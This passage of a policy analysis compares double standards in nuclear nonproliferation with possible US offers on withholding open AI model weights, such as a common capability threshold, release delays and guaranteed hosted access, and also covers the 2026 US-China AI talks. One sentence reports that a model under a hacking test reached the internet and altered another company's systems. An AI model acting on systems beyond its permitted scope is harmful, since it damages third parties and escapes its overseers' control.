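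The day after the announcement, Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that the Saudis did not respond. The agreement contains no such condition. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) adds that Trump had also seemed to backtrack on enrichment. Even so, on December 3 AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month, because Congress had not blocked it. The White House still maintained that cooperation would wait until Saudi Arabia joined the accords.

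The UAE therefore has, or will soon have, good grounds to reopen its own agreement. Ganapathy doubts it would do so immediately, and it may never want centrifuges. But under the clause, a concession Washington makes to one country can spread to another that was content without it. The Arms Control Association also expects Iran to be harder to persuade. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other members without weapons don't face, and Trump has suggested he wants it to stop enriching for 15 to 20 years.

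### Whether unfairness changes what states do

A government can resent unequal treatment without acting on it. Most research on how governments respond has looked at Article VI and asked whether disarmament by the nuclear states makes other countries more willing to support nonproliferation.

In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) statistically compared the size of the American arsenal in each year from 1945 to 2011 with several outcomes: whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb, and how governments voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them, and the result held when he used different measures or only part of the data. In his view, security, economics and politics explain these decisions, and the size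 of the American arsenal has little or no influence on them.

This is decent evidence that American warhead cuts will not dissuade a country that badly wants a bomb, but it is weaker evidence about double standards in general. Every country faced the same American arsenal in a given year, so 67 years of data contain at most 67 different arsenal sizes, and much else changed over those decades. Warhead numbers are also a poor measure of unfairness, because they would have been the same whether or not India got its exemption.

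Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected the arguments for and against a link between the two rather than running a statistical test. He sorted them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and asked how widely each one could apply. For example, some states worry only about a regional rival, so American disarmament means little to them. But the rival may itself be a recognised nuclear power, as China is for India. Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation.

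Knopf's policy brief on the same research, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, explains why fairness could matter even to a state that doesn't want the bomb. People who feel cheated often refuse to cooperate, even when refusing hurts them. A government might therefore reject new inspections, or decline to help punish a violator, even though it doesn't want anyone else to get nuclear weapons. Knopf also points out that these governments focus less on warhead totals than on whether the nuclear states seem to intend to keep their weapons indefinitely.

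Part of Knopf's argument is weak. He reasons that some link probably exists because no argument against one applies in every case. That may be true, but it doesn't show how strong the link is, and Knopf himself expects the effect to be modest.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig mostly tested which countries build nuclear weapons or help others build them, while Knopf's best argument is about which countries help enforce the rules. Kroenig's only test of enforcement uses Security Council votes, and the council has 15 members at a time, so most of the governments that complain about fairness rarely vote there. In 2009, a bipartisan American commission warned that some countries might not support nonproliferation efforts if the nuclear states took no further steps, a warning the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes in a reply to Kroenig. The warning reflected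 what experienced officials expected, but they had not measured the effect.

Brazil comes closer to a real example. It called the NPT discriminatory and stayed out until 1998. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out accepting further obligations under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not adopted the Additional Protocol. Brazil also has enrichment technology that it doesn't want inspectors to see too closely, so fairness may not be its main reason, though the two motives are hard to separate. Most of the harm from a double standard may come from giving a respectable argument to a government that already had another reason to refuse.

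### How the treaty survived

In the 1960s, some experts predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) finds that the number of nuclear-armed states had not grown in 30 years, because South Africa gave up its weapons while North Korea built some. He attributes this partly to wide support for the norm against proliferation, cooperation between the major powers, and American promises to defend allies. A country under American protection has less need for its own nuclear weapons, even if it considers the Nonproliferation Treaty unfair.

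In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. Governments without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage, the threat to let the treaty expire, in return for promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. At the 2000 review conference, members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. One was to bring a treaty banning nuclear tests into force, but the US Senate had rejected that treaty the year before and has never reversed its decision.

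Review conferences take place about every five years and can adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2010 conference adopted one, but those in 2005, 2015 and 2022 did not. Not all of these failures were about unequal obligations. In 2015 members disagreed about the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia refused to accept a text that mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

Members scheduled the next conference for April 27 to May 22, 2026, in New York, and the months before it were bad for the treaty. The Atlantic Council reports that New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February with nothing to replace it. It also cites an American estimate that China will have about a thousand warheads by 2030. At the end of February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

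The most organised protest against the double standard was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to have, use or threaten to use such weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. But the countries behind it stayed in the NPT and kept their own promises under it. They were angry that the NPT was unfair, but still preferred it to a world in which their neighbours could build bombs.

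### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Enrichment is the part of nuclear policy most like open weights. A centrifuge plant can make fuel or bomb material, and a set of weights can help a hospital or a hacker. In both cases the leading state would rather share the product than the technology. Countries that import reactor fuel depend on continued deliveries, much as users of a hosted model depend on continued access. A "black box" enrichment plant resembles an American data centre abroad that runs a model without giving the host country its weights. Egypt and Türkiye disliked the American nuclear terms and went to Russia, and a country that dislikes American terms on AI can similarly go to a Chinese developer.

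The comparison fails on the physical facts. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Making either takes an industrial plant, and inspectors can weigh the stock and look for traces of it in dust. They can miss things, since centrifuges fit into small hidden sites, but if a country moves a kilogram of plutonium, the stock it came from is a kilogram short. Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged. A 123 agreement lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device made with them or breaks its promises on inspections, but that right would be worthless for downloaded weights.

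Exceptions do more harm in AI than in nuclear nonproliferation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption let only India buy nuclear fuel, and Pakistan had to find its own supplier. If Washington exempted one American company from a rule against publishing dangerous weights, every country would get the weights.

An AI agreement would also be much easier to defy than the nuclear rules. A bomb programme costs billions, takes years, and risks sanctions or war, which may be why Kroenig found that any resentment other countries felt wasn't reflected in the number of bombs. A government that loses patience with an AI agreement can let its companies download a model that afternoon. Brazil's refusal of extra inspections is probably the better guide, because refusing had few consequences and a complaint about fairness was enough to justify it.

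Private ownership matters mainly because of the laws that apply to it. Private companies built the reprocessing plant that Ford and Carter stopped, but they needed federal licences to run it, whereas an AI developer needs no licence to publish weights. Reagan's reversal was harmless because a company would still have had to spend heavily on reprocessing before it had any plutonium. A developer that had obeyed a rule against publishing weights would already have the finished file and could post it the day the rule ended.

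AI has one advantage over the nuclear case, because a rule on model weights could bar every developer, American or Chinese, from publishing a model above the same capability threshold. The NPT divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and later good behaviour cannot change a country's status. Under a rule on weights, Brazil would still have a grievance like the one over Article VI, because the companies that built such models would own them and Brazil would not. But Washington could reduce that grievance by sharing access to the models, which it could never do with its warheads.

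## Offers that would fit American policy, and what each would require

The US government wants companies to publish open models, while a restraint bargain requires some weights to stay private. These aims conflict only when they concern the same models. A government could encourage developers to release models below a capability threshold and forbid them to release models above it, much as it can promote its drug industry and still ban unsafe medicines. Other countries would find it hard to call this a double standard if the threshold were the same for every developer.

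### Why the threshold has to be the same for everyone

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues thought Washington might adopt a "tier-based" policy of this kind, encouraging open release up to a threshold and protecting the most advanced models as national security assets. But a threshold that protects an American lead would move whenever the lead changed, and no other country would have a reason to respect it. Countries could more easily agree on a threshold based on danger. China, for example, has its own reasons to prevent the online release of a model that helps novices make pathogens, wherever the model comes from.

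Current policy instead treats models differently based on how companies distribute them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a hacking test, it reached the internet because of a testing firm's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. The August framework would exempt that version from the review that closed models may face. MacCarthy wants a single review for open and closed models, American and foreign, and a ban on any that fail.

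Even with a common threshold, the Commerce Department might have to promote open models while deciding which ones to block. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress could similarly give decisions about weights to another agency, or let Commerce promote only models that had passed the test.

### Four offers compared

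MacCarthy (2026) proposes something close to a common threshold in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. A neutral technical body would set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets common limits, but on training.

Washington could instead guarantee partners access to closed models and promise nothing about open ones. The memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests this kind of deal, in exchange for safety and security commitments.

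The other two offers are hypothetical and included for comparison. Under a fixed delay, American companies would wait six months after launching an advanced model before publishing its weights, and partners could use the hosted version in the meantime. This resembles the staged release that Özcan and colleagues recommend for some frontier models. A better-terms clause, like the one in the Emirates' nuclear agreement, would let each partner claim any better terms that Washington gave another.

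| | Common threshold | Fixed delay | Guaranteed access | Better-terms clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington promises | No American company will publish weights above the threshold | Companies will wait six months, and partners will have access meanwhile | Partners will keep access to the best closed models | Partners can claim any better terms given to another |
| Policy that must change | The exemption for open models, and the lack of power to block a release | The lack of power to delay a release, and unclear rules on foreign access | Commerce's freedom to cut off foreigners without notice | Secrecy about who gets access and on what terms |
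| How a partner can check | Test the weights that companies publish | Compare the launch and publication dates | Use the service and test its quality | Read the other agreements |
| How it fails | A foreign company publishes a comparable model | A foreign company publishes one during the delay | Washington cuts off access in a crisis | Washington treats every partner equally badly |
| Can Washington deliver? | Probably not without a new law | Partly, if companies volunteer | Only if companies also agree | Yes, for terms it controls |
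| Does it have reason to honour the promise? | Yes for biological weapons, less clearly for hacking | Yes, while the delay helps defenders | Yes, until security seems more important | Yes, if it wants partners to stay |
| Would it survive a new president? | Poorly without a statute | Somewhat better, because less is at stake | Poorly without a binding agreement | Only as long as the main agreement |

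Guaranteed access fits current policy best because American companies could keep publishing whatever they liked. But it hardly counts as a bargain about restraint, since it wouldn't keep any dangerous weights off the internet. Only the common threshold would keep them off for longer than a few months, and it would require the largest change in American law.

### An equal rule that mainly restricts China

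A common threshold could still restrict one country much more than another. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. On Raschka's index, the leading American open model trailed the leading Chinese one by 84 days in early December. If Washington proposed a threshold just above the Chinese model, Moonshot could not publish its next improvement, while Amazon might have almost three months before the rule affected it. The index measures general ability, so a threshold based on danger might affect the two companies differently. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little, because they mostly keep their best weights private.

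Hedlin thinks the United States needs frontier open models of its own, partly because the two countries' promises would be comparable if both had models that the rule affected. An American proposal would then look less like a pretext for harming China's AI industry. He wants the government to promise a total of tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay companies only on delivery.

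The safety condition matters because the government could refuse to pay for a model above the threshold. But the money would also encourage companies to get as close to the threshold as possible. Paying only for models well below it would be safer, but would leave the United States with fewer models that the rule restricted.

A less burdensome way for Washington to make the rule visibly apply to Americans would be to test closed models too, and legally forbid companies to publish the weights of any that failed. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in hacking, so the ban would probably cover it. This would place little burden on OpenAI now, but the company could not later decide to publish the weights.

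Enforcement would also have to treat American and foreign models equally. MacCarthy suggests requiring hosting sites and cloud companies to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests. If hosts didn't have to check American models too, Beijing could reasonably call the requirement a trade barrier. It might also object to the certificate being American, although MacCarthy thinks China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

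He argues that a ban could work because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use a model on an American cloud, and Washington can regulate both. He accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Both could be right, since a ban might stop a careless company, but not a determined criminal, from using a dangerous model.

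MacCarthy also wants Washington to use market access as leverage by requiring Chinese developers to pass the tests before they can reach American users. This leverage may be weaker than it seems, because a developer often earns nothing when an American company downloads its model. It would grow if more Chinese developers charged large commercial users.

Brazil could check the American promise by testing the models American companies published. But Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. Brazil might therefore get a higher danger score than Washington by giving the same model better tools, so the two governments would first need to agree on which tools to use in the tests.

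### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in 2026, and at least some of the talks concerned how companies release models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, after Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In July both countries joined a statement by the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. The statement supported open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Governments can easily agree to such general wording, but agreement becomes harder once one of them names a model that has to stay private.

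China has also tried to keep both aims. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese rules on generative AI put equal emphasis on development and security. In August he thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On September 16, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he expected the coming talks "to cover both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). His statement is the clearest evidence that open weights were on the agenda. At the talks in New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

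Trump and Xi agreed on an alert channel and a regular dialogue later that week. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A hacking attack by an AI system might qualify, but it is unclear whether either government would have to warn the other before one of its own companies published dangerous weights.

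In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good methods for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned no agreement in that account on which models companies could publish. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

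Sharing test methods could still be a step towards a common threshold, because the two governments can't agree on one until they agree on how to measure danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such discussions "delicate but doable". They are delicate because a method for testing a dangerous ability can resemble a method for creating it. Hedlin adds that Washington could share ways of making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

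Some American officials and advisers want the talks to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He might accept a common threshold if each government wrote and enforced its own law, but he almost certainly would not accept an international body with power over releases.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised negotiators in July to exchange technical practices and not to discuss open-source policy or access to American models. By August, MacCarthy hoped the talks would begin joint efforts to control dangerous models. Technical exchanges could come first, but they could not produce a rule on open weights unless negotiators discussed the subject.

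An agreed rule would still need an institution to apply it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. China also has many agencies with an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to judge the risks of frontier models.

### What a six-month delay would change

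Washington could start a fixed delay on publishing weights without waiting for Beijing. The June order already describes voluntary early access for trusted partners, and the administration could say which foreign governments qualify. Companies could promise to wait six months before publishing weights and could sell hosted access in the meantime. They might accept this more readily than a permanent ban.

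Chinese companies have already used short delays, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. A six-month delay would be much longer, but the practice would be familiar.

A delay would also limit the damage if a later president abandoned the promise. Suppose American companies launch one advanced model every two months. After 12 years of a permanent ban, they would be withholding the weights of 72 models and could release them all if the ban ended. Many would be obsolete by then, but the newest might be very dangerous. With a six-month delay, no more than about three models would be waiting for release at any time.

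Brazil would also get a copy it could keep if the company later published the weights. A government that fears losing hosted access would therefore find a delay easier to accept than a permanent ban. But Washington would be promising only that companies would not publish early. It has no general power to make them publish when the delay ends, and Anthropic could keep its weights private forever without breaking the agreement.

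The release of an equivalent Chinese model would make the rest of the delay nearly worthless to partners. A delay also gives too little protection against biological weapons if defences take years to develop. Washington would therefore have to combine the delay with a higher threshold above which companies could never publish weights.

Some small developers publish weights without running a service of their own, so they would need an exemption or a cloud company to host the model during the delay. The agreement would also have to say when an updated model counts as new. If every small update restarted the six months, a company could postpone publication indefinitely. If no update did, it could make an old model much more dangerous and publish it immediately.

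A mandatory delay might be hard to defend in court, because six months is a long wait under a licensing system that is supposed to produce quick decisions. A voluntary delay would avoid that problem, but any company could abandon it as soon as a competitor published a better model.

### Making a promise of access believable

After the June cut-off, a foreign government would want to know what a guarantee of access means in an emergency. Washington would probably insist on being able to suspend a model with a serious flaw. If Washington alone could also decide what counts as an emergency, the guarantee would be worth little.

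One possible solution is to borrow a rule from trade agreements, which often require a country to treat foreign goods no worse than its own. Washington could promise not to suspend a partner's access unless it also suspended access for Americans. This rule is also hypothetical, but it would have forbidden the June order. That order required a licence only for foreigners' access, although Anthropic responded by switching the models off for Americans too. The rule would still allow a shutdown for a dangerous flaw, and officials would have a strong reason to use that power sparingly because it would also hurt American customers.

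The rule would need an exception for a partner that broke the agreement, since Washington's ability to cut off that partner makes hosted access useful in a bargain. The partner could ask for evidence and a short notice period, except when someone was using its access to carry out an attack. Those protections would also make it harder to cut off access for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over tariffs.

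Companies set prices, retire old models and decide whom to serve, so the US government can't guarantee these terms by itself. It could buy capacity for its partners or require a company to reserve some, but otherwise it can promise only not to interfere. The Stanford memo reports that philanthropic organisations already arrange access between American AI companies and some developing countries. A private contract can settle price and service, but the company must still obey an export order.

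A partner would notice immediately if its access stopped, but might not notice if the service got worse. The September advisory on distillation suggested that companies could quietly give worse answers to suspected copiers. Brazil could check for this by regularly running the same set of questions and comparing its results with those of a trusted user in the United States.

The Stanford memo treats the credibility of such an offer across administrations as an unsolved problem. A guarantee would be more believable if breaking it carried a penalty that a later president could not easily avoid. For example, the US government could put money in an account outside its control, to be paid to partners if it wrongly cut them off. The payment might cover the cost of moving to another model, but it could not restore a hospital's service the same day.

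### What better terms would include

A better-terms clause would be a useful addition to another offer but almost worthless alone. If Washington denied access to every partner, none would have better terms to claim. The June order would not have violated such a clause, because it restricted all foreigners alike.

The clause would help if Washington treated partners differently. Suppose Japan gets new models on launch day and Brazil waits three months. Brazil could ask for launch-day access, but Washington might reply that Japan had accepted stricter inspections in return. A fair clause would give Brazil Japan's terms if it also accepted Japan's obligations. Brazil would need access to Japan's agreement, including any side letters, to know what to ask for.

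The clause could also spread dangerous concessions. If Washington let Japan keep a copy of a model's weights in a government data centre, Brazil and India could ask for copies too. Each copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. The clause might therefore have to cover only hosted access. Otherwise, Washington would have a reason to refuse even a well-protected exception for one partner.

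Partners could also insist that the clause apply when an American company publishes the weights of a comparable model. Countries outside the agreement would then have the model without accepting any limits, which is a better deal than Brazil got. If Brazil could then reduce its own obligations, Washington would lose part of the bargain whenever it allowed such a release. This would give American officials a diplomatic reason to stop companies from publishing those weights, even if no law required it. A Chinese release would not count, because Washington had not allowed it, though it would reduce the value of Brazil's hosted access by just as much.
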